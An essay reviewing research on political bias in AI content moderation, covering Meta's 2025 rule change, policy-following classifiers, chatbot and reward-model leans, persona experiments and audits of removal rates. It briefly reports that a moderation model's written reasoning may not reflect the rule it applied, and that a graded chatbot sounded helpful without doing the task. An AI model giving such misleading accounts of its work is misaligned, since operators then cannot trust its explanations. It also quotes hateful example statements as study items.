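| Muslims are mentally ill | Comes down | Comes down | Comes down |
| Republicans are mentally ill | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

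Meta defended the change as a correction towards neutrality. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that people should be able to say on its platforms what they can say on television or in Congress. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studies moderation, told The Intercept that calling the new rules more neutral was "a farce and a lie", and that drawing such lines had always been political. Her second point applies to the old rules too. Meta used to treat calling trans people ill as an attack on them, and now treats it as a contribution to a debate. The two sides disagree about which it is, so Meta can't write a rule on the subject that both will find neutral.

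Even a company's own staff can misapply its rules. After The Intercept published the materials, Meta said it had mistakenly labeled one example about a transgender teenager "Allow." Reviewers who learned from that example could have repeated the mistake in thousands of decisions, and a classifier trained on those decisions would have learned it too.

### Models that read the policy

After a change like Meta's, a trained classifier keeps applying the old rule until developers retrain it. A model that reads the policy, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, can apply the new wording to the next post. OpenAI says it can update the policies for its in-house version faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches new models with strict policies and adjusts them later.

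This works only if the model follows the policy instead of relying on a general sense of what is offensive. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained a small model, CoPE, in a way meant to make it rely on the policy's wording. For each of seven subjects, including hate speech, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some subjects they also made smaller changes, such as removing one group from the protected list. They labelled the same posts under each version, so a post could be a violation in one training example and acceptable in another. A model that had learned only what hate speech usually looks like would get many of these examples wrong.

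On posts and policies kept out of training, CoPE had an F1 score of 91 for hate speech, compared with 87 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Both scored 84 on an outside hate-speech dataset. CoPE scored lower for harassment, at 73, but still well above GPT-4o's 30.

The results show that a model can learn to apply unfamiliar policies well, at least when the policies are clear. The researchers rewrote each policy until different wordings of it produced nearly the same labels, and they avoided rules that required guessing an author's intentions. An exception for "political and religious discourse" is harder to apply than rules like these. A good average score doesn't show how often the model changes its label when the policy changes, because many posts violate every version of the policy or none.

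OpenAI's test with several policies at once was harder. OpenAI reports that further training for policy work raised the larger gpt-oss model's score from 32.5% to 46.3%. The scores are low partly because the model has to be right on every policy at once. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would be right on all five only 47% of the time. OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can include language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given, so an operator who reads a plausible explanation can't be sure that the model applied the rule.

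### Do models follow the criterion they are given?

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested this by giving models the same text under different rules. They used three short criteria:

- **Appearance:** the text is unsafe if offensive or otherwise sensitive expressions are severe, repeated or dominant.
- **Intention:** it is unsafe if the author expresses or encourages harmful behaviour.
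- **Demonstration:** it is unsafe if it contains practical instructions or details that someone could copy.

The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" is unsafe under the intention criterion but safe under the demonstration criterion, because it asks for instructions without giving any. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the four models tested, classified it as unsafe under both. The other three were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the small Qwen2.5-7B.

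The texts came from four existing datasets, including 20,000 comments from Civil Comments and 5,000 items from Toxic-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Because these datasets had no labels for each criterion, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate every text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as how strongly the author supports the behaviour described. Fixed formulas then turned the ratings into labels. For instance, a text counted as unsafe under the intention criterion if it scored above 3 for both harmful themes and support, and its support score was more than 2 points higher than its score for critical distance.

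The main measure is how often a model gave the right verdict under both criteria. The table shows the range across the four models for intention and demonstration:

| Dataset | Both right when the criteria agree | Both right when they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 74–99% | 25–31% |
| X-Sensitive | 65–98% | 22–39% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 71–91% | 24–53% |
| Toxic-Chat | 24–59% | 6–17% |

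When two criteria conflict, flipping a coin for each verdict would get both right 25% of the time, and giving the same verdict under both would never get both right. The models did worse than chance on Toxic-Chat, which suggests that they often gave the same verdict whatever the criterion. They did better when appearance conflicted with intention, getting both verdicts right in 54 to 78% of cases on X-Sensitive.

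Errors in the reference labels explain some of the failures. Five people with research experience in language processing checked 200 examples, and their majority verdict matched the reference label 84% of the time for intention and 98% for demonstration. If those errors were independent, a model that always agreed with the human majority would still match both reference labels about 82% of the time, far more often than the tested models did. But on Toxic-Chat the models also did poorly when the criteria agreed, so part of the problem there may be the labels or the texts. The gap on Civil Comments is better evidence that the models don't reliably switch criteria.

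The criteria were only a sentence or two long, like the short definition that left Röttger and colleagues' labellers disagreeing. Zhang and colleagues concede that clearer instructions might help, and newer models may also do better. The study didn't test political distinctions. A model that confuses intentions with instructions might still follow a rule that removes one group from a protected list.

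In *GMP*, a benchmark with rules about particular groups, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in models, which had particular trouble when a rule became more permissive. They tested more than 20 models on 2,000 texts under four sets of rules. Hate based on nationality, for example, was a violation in comments on a live news broadcast but not in the chat of a video-game tournament. Three language models supplied most of the labels, and human experts decided when all three disagreed.

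If that holds for policies like Meta's, a model given the written policy might keep flagging "Trans people are mentally ill" after the platform had decided to allow it. This would partly support the premise that what a model has already learned affects how it interprets a policy. But Dong and colleagues link the problem to safety training, in which developers choose what to discourage, so the norm that persists may not be the majority's.

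### Does the policy itself follow the majority?

A defender of the majority argument can reply that the majority could still influence the policy if its writers follow public opinion, the law or advertisers.

Meta appealed to public opinion. In *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, Schneider (2025) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, called the old limits on speech about immigration and gender "out of touch with mainstream discourse". He also cited recent elections as a catalyst (Fortune, 2025). These statements suggest that politics influenced the decision, but people don't vote on moderation rules in an election. An American election is an even poorer guide to the opinions of users in other countries, where the policy also applies. Meta wasn't following the majority view of its own staff either, since some were reportedly furious about the change (Pringle, 2025, *Meta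 staffers reportedly furious after Mark Zuckerberg’s hate speech update*).

Platforms also consult outsiders. In 2022, TikTok added explicit bans on deadnaming (using a transgender person's former name) and misgendering after creators and civil society groups asked for them, The Japan Times (2022) reported. For a later revision, TikTok consulted more than 100 organisations. This is good evidence of outside influence, but the organisations consulted don't necessarily represent most users.

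The law affects some choices more clearly. YouTube says it based its definition of protected groups on existing laws and expert advice. But a platform can keep a permissive global rule and deal with illegal posts separately. Schneider writes that most European countries ban several kinds of speech that Meta now allows, and Meta gives European users a form for requesting removal on legal grounds. Sharma (2025) argues in *Meta’s recent changes to its Hateful Conduct Community Standards* that the new policy breaches Britain's Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. However, the duties Sharma relies on mainly concern illegal content, such as criminal harassment, and a single insulting post may be legal. The law therefore limits what platforms can allow but still leaves them a lot of choice.

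The evidence on advertisers is weaker. Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that a company seeking profit might restrict posts that would deter advertisers, but they don't measure this. Companies have stricter rules for advertising. Google's rule for sites that carry its ads still names gender identity, and Meta's *Hateful Conduct* page for advertisers bans slurs even in contexts where ordinary posts may include them. If advertisers care mostly about the ads and the pages around them, separate rules could satisfy them without affecting ordinary posts.

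Meta and YouTube operate in the same countries and compete for many of the same advertisers, but since January 2025 they have had different rules on whether users may call gay people mentally ill. Law, advertising and public opinion evidently allowed both rules. If a company chooses to follow the majority, the majority's view reaches the model through that choice, which the company can reverse without changing the training text or the labeller pool.

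## Language models as moderators and labellers

Chatbots usually lean left when they answer political questionnaires, but those answers are a poor guide to which posts they would remove. The best evidence that politics can affect a language model's moderation comes from experiments that tell models to play a partisan. In one experiment, large models flagged more hate against Democrats and less against Republicans when playing left-wing roles than when playing right-wing ones, although the roles barely changed their accuracy on general hate speech. Using a single model to label everything carries a different risk, because all the labels share that model's quirks.

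### How a chatbot comes to judge posts

A language model can judge posts itself or label examples for a smaller model. Running a large model on every post is expensive, so a platform may have it label several thousand examples and then train a small, fast classifier on those labels. The model replaces the labeller pool, and the classifier learns to flag what the model would have flagged. Researchers who study online speech use models in the same way. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) cites one study in which ChatGPT labelled some political texts better than crowdworkers did, and another in which models' results were uneven across 25 tests.

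A base model is a language model before developers turn it into a chatbot with example answers and preference training. The people who write and rate those answers aren't the people who wrote the web pages the model first learned from, so this later training can add a political lean that the web text lacked or remove one it had. For example, OLMo 3's example answers leaned left much more strongly than its web text.

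### Whose survey answers the models matched

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys and recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer. They then compared those probabilities with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The match on a question is

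1 − distance / (N − 1)

where N is the number of possible answers. The distance is how many steps along the answer scale, on average, the model's answers would have to move to become the group's. Suppose a group splits 60–40 on a question with two answers. A model that splits 50–50 scores 0.9, and a model that puts everything on the more popular answer scores only 0.6.

| Group | OpenAI base model (davinci) | OpenAI tuned model (text-davinci-003) | AI21 base model (j1-grande) | AI21 tuned model (j1-grande-v2-beta) |
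|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

OpenAI's base model matched moderates best, while its tuned model matched liberals best. The companies published few details of how they built their models, so the two OpenAI models may differ in more than their later training. AI21's tuned model still matched moderates best, and Santurkar and colleagues describe it as similar to the base models. But it moved slightly in the same direction as OpenAI's, with its match with conservatives falling below its match with liberals.

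The bigger change is that OpenAI's tuned model matched every group's opinions less closely than the base model did. It typically put more than 99% of the probability on a single answer, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Its answers resembled the most common ones among liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement within those groups. Something in the later training seems to have replaced divided opinion with the more common answer, as majority labels do. This partly fits the argument that models inherit the majority's leanings, but the majority views were those of liberals and moderates, not of the whole country, and the base model hadn't behaved this way.

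The tuned models matched liberal, well-educated and high-income people best, perhaps because of who rated the models' answers during training. The crowdworkers OpenAI described in a paper on a related model were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. But OpenAI hasn't said who rated answers for its commercial models, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

### Reward models that learned only facts

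A reward model scores a language model's answers during preference training, so one that scores left-leaning statements higher will push the language model left. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three public reward models, all trained on people's preferences, on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with each pair on the same topic. The three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

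To test whether the raters' opinions caused the political lean, the researchers trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets, including school science questions and claims checked against Wikipedia, and removed the political material they found, which was about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. They trained models of three sizes, and in 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, the model still favoured the left-leaning statements. The preference was usually stronger in larger models.

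The results by topic don't fit well with the idea that left-leaning statements are simply true more often. School science doesn't settle whether unions are good or the death penalty is just, yet the truth-trained models scored the left-leaning statement about 0.23 higher on labour unions and the right-leaning statement about 0.15 higher on the death penalty, according to the researchers' topic analysis. On climate change, where the scientific evidence is much clearer, the models scored the left-leaning statement only about 0.07 higher. On taxes, they scored the right-leaning statement 0.03 higher.

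Fulay and colleagues also checked whether true statements and left-leaning statements share a style, such as fewer negative words. A simple model based on short word sequences reproduced the lean for one dataset but not for the other three. The researchers do not identify the cause of the lean. They also warn that using GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the political statements may have introduced bias. If it made the left-leaning statements more plausible, a reward model could prefer them for that reason.

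Yang's (2025) follow-up, *Reward Model Perspectives*, used a different test and got a different result. It put survey questions from Santurkar and colleagues' collection to seven public reward models, which best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Four of the seven came from OpenAssistant and UltraRM, two projects whose reward models Fulay and colleagues had found to lean left. The ranking of groups was fairly consistent across models, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

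Fulay and colleagues compared scores for opposed statements, whereas Yang compared the whole spread of a model's scores with the spread of a group's answers. A reward model that scores all the answers to a question similarly will match a divided group well, whatever that group's politics, but it could still score the left-leaning statement slightly higher in most pairs. Before calling a reward model left-wing or right-wing, a developer would need to know which comparison matters for the model it is training.

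### Does training for honesty and harmlessness have to produce a left lean?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that aligned models inevitably lean left and that critics are wrong to treat this as a defect. The lean, on this view, comes mainly from later training rather than from web text. Developers train models to be harmless, which in practice means avoiding hate speech, prejudice and exclusion, all liberal priorities. They also train models to be honest, which means following the evidence and expert consensus. Because denial of climate change and of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right, an honest model will contradict the right more often. Hagendorff concludes that removing the lean would make a model less harmless or less honest.

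Some evidence suggests that the lean comes from the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot. Rozado, in *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, found left-leaning proposals in over 80% of chatbots' policy recommendations for the EU, while base models' answers were closer to the centre. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) suggests that the lean may instead come from the training text, because all the models it tested leaned left despite differences in how developers had built them. But later training is also similar in many ways across developers, so the shared lean fits either explanation.

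The step from harmlessness to liberal values is weaker, because someone has to decide which harms count. A developer could train a model to treat mockery of religion or contempt for the police as harmful. Hagendorff acknowledges that training might instead emphasise community, authority and sacredness, but says that developers don't currently consider those values. If so, the lean follows from what developers chose to include rather than from the idea of avoiding harm.

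Honesty can only settle questions of fact. An honest model has to say that the climate is warming, but it doesn't have to favour a particular carbon tax. Hagendorff cites an experiment by Fulay and colleagues as evidence that truthfulness increases the lean, but in that experiment the lean was strongest on unions and reversed on the death penalty. A lean can also make a model less accurate. The 2026 study *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* tested models on economic cause and effect and found that the size and direction of the lean varied between model families. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better when the correct answer was pro-market. If a model makes more mistakes in one political direction, more honesty should reduce its lean.

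Political slant also varies so much between models, versions and prompts that "inevitable" is a strong word for it. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini leaned right and GPT leaned furthest left of the four models tested. Meta halved the rate of strongly slanted answers between two versions of Llama. Harrison (2025) describes research by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors in which users saw a left slant in popular chatbots, but a small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral. Hagendorff could reply that models with less of a left slant are less harmless or less honest than the others, but without independent evidence, that reply would make the claim of inevitability true by definition.

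A more modest version of the argument is plausible. Developers who define harm as they do now will probably get left-leaning answers from their models unless they work to prevent this. The lean would then be a predictable result of a company's choices, much like a hate-speech policy that protects some groups more than others.

### What political questionnaires measure

Most studies of chatbots' politics make the model agree or disagree with a statement. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) instead had Llama 3.1 8B freely complete 84 unfinished sentences, both before and after fine-tuning. The base model took sides, but not always the same one. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people" and called abortion access "a right, not a privilege". The tuned model responded to political prompts with neutral descriptions or arguments on both sides.

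Tam suggests that the left lean in other studies may partly come from questionnaires that don't let a model answer with a balanced list of arguments. The experiment covers one small model, so it can't explain the whole literature. It also offers little reassurance about moderation, because a moderation model can't give a balanced answer and has to either remove a post or leave it up. The tuned model also kept an internal pattern that distinguishes Republican from Democratic language, and Tam warns that prompts that draw out a user's party could bring partisan answers back.

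Even on forced-choice questions, the result depends on how the researcher asks. Debevc and colleagues gave eight models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that produces an economic score (left to right) and a social score (libertarian to authoritarian), each from −10 to 10. They varied the language, instructions, answer format and order of options across 300 combinations for each condition. The larger models leaned left and libertarian on average. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

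Some changes had much larger effects. With the answers in their usual order, a model that always chose the first one would score 4.36 towards the authoritarian end. When models wrote out an answer before choosing, an instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" moved their social scores 0.59 to 3.12 points towards the authoritarian end. Someone who ran the test only once could easily mistake such an effect for a political opinion.

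A score near the centre is just as ambiguous. The smallest Gemma model scored close to zero, but only about 50% of its answers pointed left or libertarian, which is what guessing would produce. For the largest Gemma model the figure was about 70%. Some small models may look moderate only because they don't respond consistently to the statements, which may help explain why Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, found larger models closer to left-wing parties on a German voting-advice questionnaire. They used different models and a different test, so this explanation is only a possibility.

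### Does a political role change what a model flags?

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested models' moderation verdicts as well as their political opinions. They had six models answer the Political Compass Test in the role of 200,000 invented people, each given as a short description. For each model, they selected 400 personas with extreme scores, 100 from each corner of the compass. They made a second selection of 200 from the far economic left and 200 from the far economic right. The models judged the same content in every role.

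On 10,000 posts from a general hate-speech dataset, playing a persona hardly changed the models' average accuracy, which rose from 78.0% to 78.3% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 80.8% to 81.3% for Qwen2.5 32B. But Llama was stricter in left-libertarian roles, flagging 36.7% of posts compared with 31.5% in right-authoritarian roles. In the left-libertarian roles it missed fewer hateful posts (17% against 26%) but wrongly flagged more acceptable ones (the published figures imply about 24% against 20%).

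A stricter moderator isn't necessarily a partisan one, so Civelli and colleagues also used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. The dataset's labels marked all of them as hateful. The table shows the share that the two larger text models flagged in left-wing and right-wing roles:

| Group under attack | Llama 70B, left role | Llama 70B, right role | Qwen 32B, left role | Qwen 32B, right role |
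|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% | 54.0% | 37.3% |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% | 49.8% | 44.4% |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% | 48.4% | 35.1% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% | 44.1% | 50.4% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% | 45.1% | 51.4% |
| Conservatives | 53.9% | 61.6% | 43.4% | 50.9% |

Both models were stricter about attacks on the side they were playing. The posts in each row are the same, so the role must have caused the difference. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B instead flagged more in left-wing roles, whichever side a post attacked. It flagged 51% of attacks on Republicans in left-wing roles and 41% in right-wing roles. A model may need to be more capable to play a partisan convincingly, but two larger models are too few to establish a trend.

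In the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026), Gianluca Demartini, who led the research, said the result showed an "underlying risk that LLMs will lean towards certain perspectives". The experiment supports this for models given extreme political personas. It is much weaker evidence about an ordinary chatbot, because the breakdown by political target has no figures for models without a persona. Since every post was hateful, the experiment also can't show whether a persona leads a model to remove more of one side's acceptable posts.

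Debevc and colleagues also gave their eight models political roles, and tested them on 13,320 posts, half of them hateful, about ten groups. They measured how much each part of the prompt changed a model's average estimate, from 0 to 1, that a post was hateful. Political roles and their wording accounted for a standard deviation of at most 0.13 in that estimate.

Model size and the group under attack seemed to matter more. The researchers measured how often a model without a persona scored a random hateful post above a random acceptable one, where 0.5 is guessing. The figure averaged about 0.52 across the ten groups for the smallest Gemma model and 0.69 for the largest. The average across all eight models ranged from 0.57 for posts about women to 0.69 for posts about LGBTQ+ people.

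These numbers are hard to compare directly, because one describes changes in a score and the others describe how well a model separates two kinds of post. A change of 0.13 could also reverse the decision on a post close to the threshold. Averaging over all ten groups may have hidden some effects of the roles. If a role made a model stricter about attacks on Muslims and more lenient about attacks on Christians, the average might not change.

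The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because political roles had modest effects on general hate-speech detection in both. The large partisan gaps appeared when Civelli and colleagues tested attacks on political groups, and none of the ten groups Debevc and colleagues studied was political. To find out whether a model is partisan, a platform needs to test it on political content, because a general hate-speech test could miss partisan differences.

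Models also treated groups unequally without being assigned a role. The largest Gemma model caught 80% of the hateful posts about Black people and 60% of those about Christians. It also wrongly flagged about 63% of the acceptable posts about Black people, compared with 25% of those about Christians, judging from its published precision. The model leans left on the questionnaire, but these differences don't fit a simple left-wing pattern, because it also caught more of the hate against white people (69%) than against women (59%).

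### When one model replaces the labeller pool

Kotte's audit shows how much labels can depend on which model supplies them. It compared three models with seven billion parameters each, Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on six tasks that involved labelling tweets. The audit looked for social-desirability bias, a tendency to give the answer that seems most acceptable instead of the most accurate one. On harmful language, the models made opposite mistakes:

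| Task | Model | Harmful tweets missed | Acceptable tweets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Hate speech | Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% |
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Offensive language | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Offensive language | Qwen2.5 | 26.3% | 18.1% |

Human annotators labelled 43% of the tweets in the first task as hate speech. Mistral labelled 75.2% as hate speech, so a classifier trained on Mistral's labels would probably be far too strict. Zephyr's total was exactly 43%, because it missed as many hateful tweets as it wrongly flagged acceptable ones. A developer who checked only the total would not have noticed these errors.

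Social desirability is a less convincing explanation for these errors than their size might suggest, because it fits mistakes in either direction. It could make a model reluctant to call anything hateful or eager to condemn anything doubtful. Kotte also cautions that the three models differ in both their original and later training, so the audit can't identify the cause. Larger, newer models may make fewer errors of both kinds.

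All three models underestimated the share of tweets against abortion. Human annotators labelled 67.5% of the tweets as against abortion, while Zephyr labelled 27.9% that way and the other two models 43.9% each. The models labelled too many tweets as neutral, which Kotte contrasts with Hagendorff's argument because they didn't consistently take one side. Adding language about safety and fairness to the instructions lowered Mistral's estimate further, to 37.1%.

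A model that relabels the same proportion of tweets on each side as neutral can still look politically biased in the totals. If it relabelled a third of each side's tweets, the share labelled as opposing abortion would fall by 22.5 percentage points, while the share labelled as supporting it, which started at only 16.4%, would fall by about 5.5.

A model's mistakes also spread further than one labeller's. Suppose 100 people label 1,000 posts each, and one of them mistakenly treats every mention of deportation as hateful. That mistake affects at most 1% of the labels. If a model that makes the same mistake labels all 100,000 posts, it marks every post that mentions deportation as hateful, and the classifier has no counterexamples to learn from.

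Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't reproduce the disagreement in a varied pool of people, so that disagreement is lost before the developer chooses between majority labels and soft labels. If the model calls a post hateful 99% of the time, ten independent runs will all call it hateful about nine times in ten. Ten people might have split six to four. The developer would then record a soft label of 1 instead of 0.6, and a post that would have stayed up under a removal threshold of 0.8 would be taken down.

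Giving a model different personas restores some variety, but models imitate some people poorly. Santurkar and colleagues found that telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually made its answers match that group's better, but only modestly, and the gaps between groups remained. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that tuned models can't fully imitate people with less benevolent attitudes, so simulated samples include too few of them. In Debevc and colleagues' tests, an authoritarian-left role moved about three-quarters of the economic answers in the requested direction but only about 48% of the social ones, no better than chance. A simulated pool could therefore have the right number of personas from each side and still lack some of their views.

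Using several models helps only if their mistakes differ. In Kotte's hate-speech test, two of the three models flagged more than half of the acceptable tweets, so a majority vote could easily have repeated the error. Models can also apply different standards of fairness. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 both graded how evenly chatbots treated opposing political requests. The two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

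## How to tell a leaning model from unequal removals

The number of posts removed from each political side doesn't by itself show whether a moderation model leans, because it depends on how often each side breaks the rules as well as on the model's mistakes. A platform can remove far more posts from one side than from the other while treating both alike, or remove equal numbers while treating them differently.

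Suppose two platforms each carry 1,000 posts from side A and 1,000 from side B. On the first platform, 10% of side A's posts and 5% of side B's break the rule. An even-handed model catches 80% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the non-violating posts, whichever side wrote them. On the second platform, 5% of each side's posts break the rule. Its model also catches 80% of the violations, but it wrongly flags 4% of side A's non-violating posts and 2% of side B's.

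| Model and side | Violations | Caught | Wrongly removed | Total removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed model, side A | 100 | 80 | 18 | 98 |
| Even-handed model, side B | 50 | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| Leaning model, side A | 50 | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Leaning model, side B | 50 | 40 | 19 | 59 |

The even-handed model removes 39 more posts from side A than from side B, while the leaning model removes only 19 more, so anyone who judged by the totals would mistake the even-handed model for the leaning one.

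The share of a side's posts that a model removes is

v × c + (1 − v) × f

where v is the share of posts that break the rule, c is the share of violations the model catches and f is its false positive rate. A removal count gives one number, and many combinations of v, c and f can produce it. If side B broke the rule in 7.4% of its posts instead of 5%, for example, the leaning model would remove about 78 posts from each side, and the totals would hide its lean completely.

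The share of removals reversed on appeal can mislead too. If the even-handed platform restored every post it had wrongly removed, it would reverse 18% of its removals from side A (18 of 98) and 32% of those from side B (19 of 59). Side B would seem to be treated worse, although the model wrongly flags the same share of each side's acceptable posts. To calculate a false positive rate, an auditor also has to count the acceptable posts that stayed up, which removal and appeal figures don't include.

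### Suspensions after the 2020 election

After the 2020 US presidential election, Twitter suspended Donald Trump's supporters much more often than Joe Biden's. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) measures this gap and tests an explanation other than bias. From 100,000 users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, the researchers randomly chose 4,500 who had used #Trump2020 and 4,500 who had used #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

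The researchers also looked at which news sites these people had linked to in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites, a third of them mainstream, a third hyper-partisan and a third fake news. By those ratings, the Trump group shared far more links to low-quality sites.

Conservatives often accuse fact-checkers of favouring the left, so the researchers also collected ratings from a politically balanced sample of 970 laypeople. By their ratings, the median Trump supporter still shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden supporter. The difference remained even when only the Republicans' ratings counted, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* The lay raters don't seem to have marked sites down just for leaning right,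 because they rated the New York Post and the Daily Mail relatively highly, along with the New York Times.

A policy against misinformation that ignored politics would therefore probably have led to more suspensions of Trump supporters, so unequal suspensions alone don't prove bias. However, Mosleh acknowledges that the analysis can't rule out some bias at Twitter.

The similarity between the fourfold difference in links and the 4.4-fold difference in suspensions doesn't show that one explains the other. The first compares the number of links that typical users shared, and the second compares the percentage of users who lost their accounts. Suspensions need not rise in proportion to links.

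The researchers also didn't know why Twitter had suspended each account. The nine months included the attack on the US Capitol, and a suspension for incitement or spam would count the same as one for misinformation. *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) quotes a chart caption that reads "Political orientation is not a unique predictor of getting suspended". Politics and link-sharing are so closely correlated that it is hard to tell how much each contributed to suspensions.

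Rating whole sites is also a rough measure. A person who linked to an accurate article on a distrusted site counted as sharing low-quality news, while a false claim typed without a link didn't count at all. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, avoided this problem by using judgments of individual posts. They analysed Community Notes, where users of X (formerly Twitter) propose notes explaining why a post is misleading. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

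Between January 2023 and June 2024, users proposed 218,382 notes on English-language posts by people whom the researchers could identify as Republicans or Democrats. Republicans had written 60% of those posts. Among the 19,569 notes that passed the cross-party vote, 70% were on Republican posts, or 2.3 for every one on a Democratic post. In a random sample of posts, Democrats still posted more on X than Republicans did, so the gap didn't arise from Republicans posting more.

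One objection is that Democrats may write more of the notes and seek out Republican posts. Renault and colleagues reply that many of those notes would then fail the cross-party vote, which would narrow the gap, whereas the gap widened. This is good evidence that the notes on Republican posts weren't frivolous. But people can only vote on notes that someone has written, so misleading Democratic posts that nobody annotated are missing from the data.

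### Removed comments on YouTube

*Bias Misperceived* (Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, 2019) tested directly whether a partisan gap in the moderation of YouTube comments would remain after allowing for other causes. The researchers used 84,068 comments on 258 fact-checked videos. All the comments were online in January 2018, and the researchers counted those gone by June as moderated. They classed a video as left- or right-leaning according to whether Democrats or Republicans were more likely to share its channel's website on Twitter.

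Right-leaning videos lost 4.20% of their comments, compared with 2.35% for left-leaning ones. But fact-checkers had also rated more of the right-leaning videos false, and those videos attracted more dislikes and more swearing in their comments. Any of these differences could lead to more removals.

To allow for this, Jiang and colleagues gave each comment a propensity score, the estimated probability that a comment with its features would be under a right-leaning video. The features included the video's views, likes, dislikes and accuracy, how extreme its channel was, and whether the comment contained certain kinds of words. They then matched each comment with the two comments from the other side with the closest scores, and compared how often the comments on each side disappeared.

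| Comments under | Before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning videos | 2.35% | 2.51% |
| Right-leaning videos | 4.20% | 2.52% |
| Videos from centrist channels | 2.14% | 2.36% |
| Videos from extreme channels | 3.65% | 3.57% |
| True videos | 1.92% | 1.17% |
| False videos | 3.42% | 3.32% |

The partisan gap disappeared, while the gaps for extreme channels and false videos remained. The 95% confidence interval for the left–right difference ran from −0.17 to 0.16 percentage points, so this analysis gives evidence against a large gap. Jiang and colleagues conclude that people who saw only the raw figures mistook the effect of other differences for political bias.

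The left–right result was less stable than the others. When the researchers left out channels close to the political centre, the estimate moved back and forth between the two sides. When they used a lower cut-off for calling a channel extreme, they found a statistically significant partisan gap of 0.37 points. They describe this gap as having little practical impact, but it is more than a tenth of the average removal rate of 3.2%.

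It is also unclear whether YouTube's staff or software, the video's owner, or the commenter removed each comment. In a simulation, the researchers assumed that commenters had deleted up to half of the missing comments themselves, and the left–right result held. But the simulation spread those deletions evenly, and a channel's owner might well prefer to delete comments from the other side. The labels also describe the channel's politics rather than the commenter's, so a left-wing visitor's attack on a right-wing video counts toward the right.

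A more serious problem is that matching comments by their wording can hide bias. Suppose YouTube's model wrongly treated "send them back" as hateful in every context, and right-leaning commenters used the phrase more often in ordinary argument. Matching would pair each use of the phrase on one side with a use on the other. YouTube would remove both equally often, so the comparison would show no bias. The comparison can show whether YouTube treated similar wording alike, but not whether it was right to penalise that wording.

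Matching comments by their words was too crude to remove all such differences. One category covered both ordinary swearwords and racial slurs, so the researchers could have matched a mild comment with a vicious one. That could create a partisan gap or hide one, depending on which side used more slurs.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

An auditor can count false positives only after someone has decided which posts were acceptable. That decision comes from labellers or a written policy, and either may lean politically. If the same labellers label both the training data and the test data, a model that has learned their lean will look accurate.

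Suppose each side posts 100 borderline insults among its 1,000 posts, and everything else is plainly acceptable. A model removes all of side A's insults and none of side B's. Its error rates depend entirely on the answers used to check it:

| Source of the correct answers | Side A's posts | Side B's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers who object only to side A's insults | No errors | No errors |
| A policy that allows all the insults | 10% wrongly removed | No errors |
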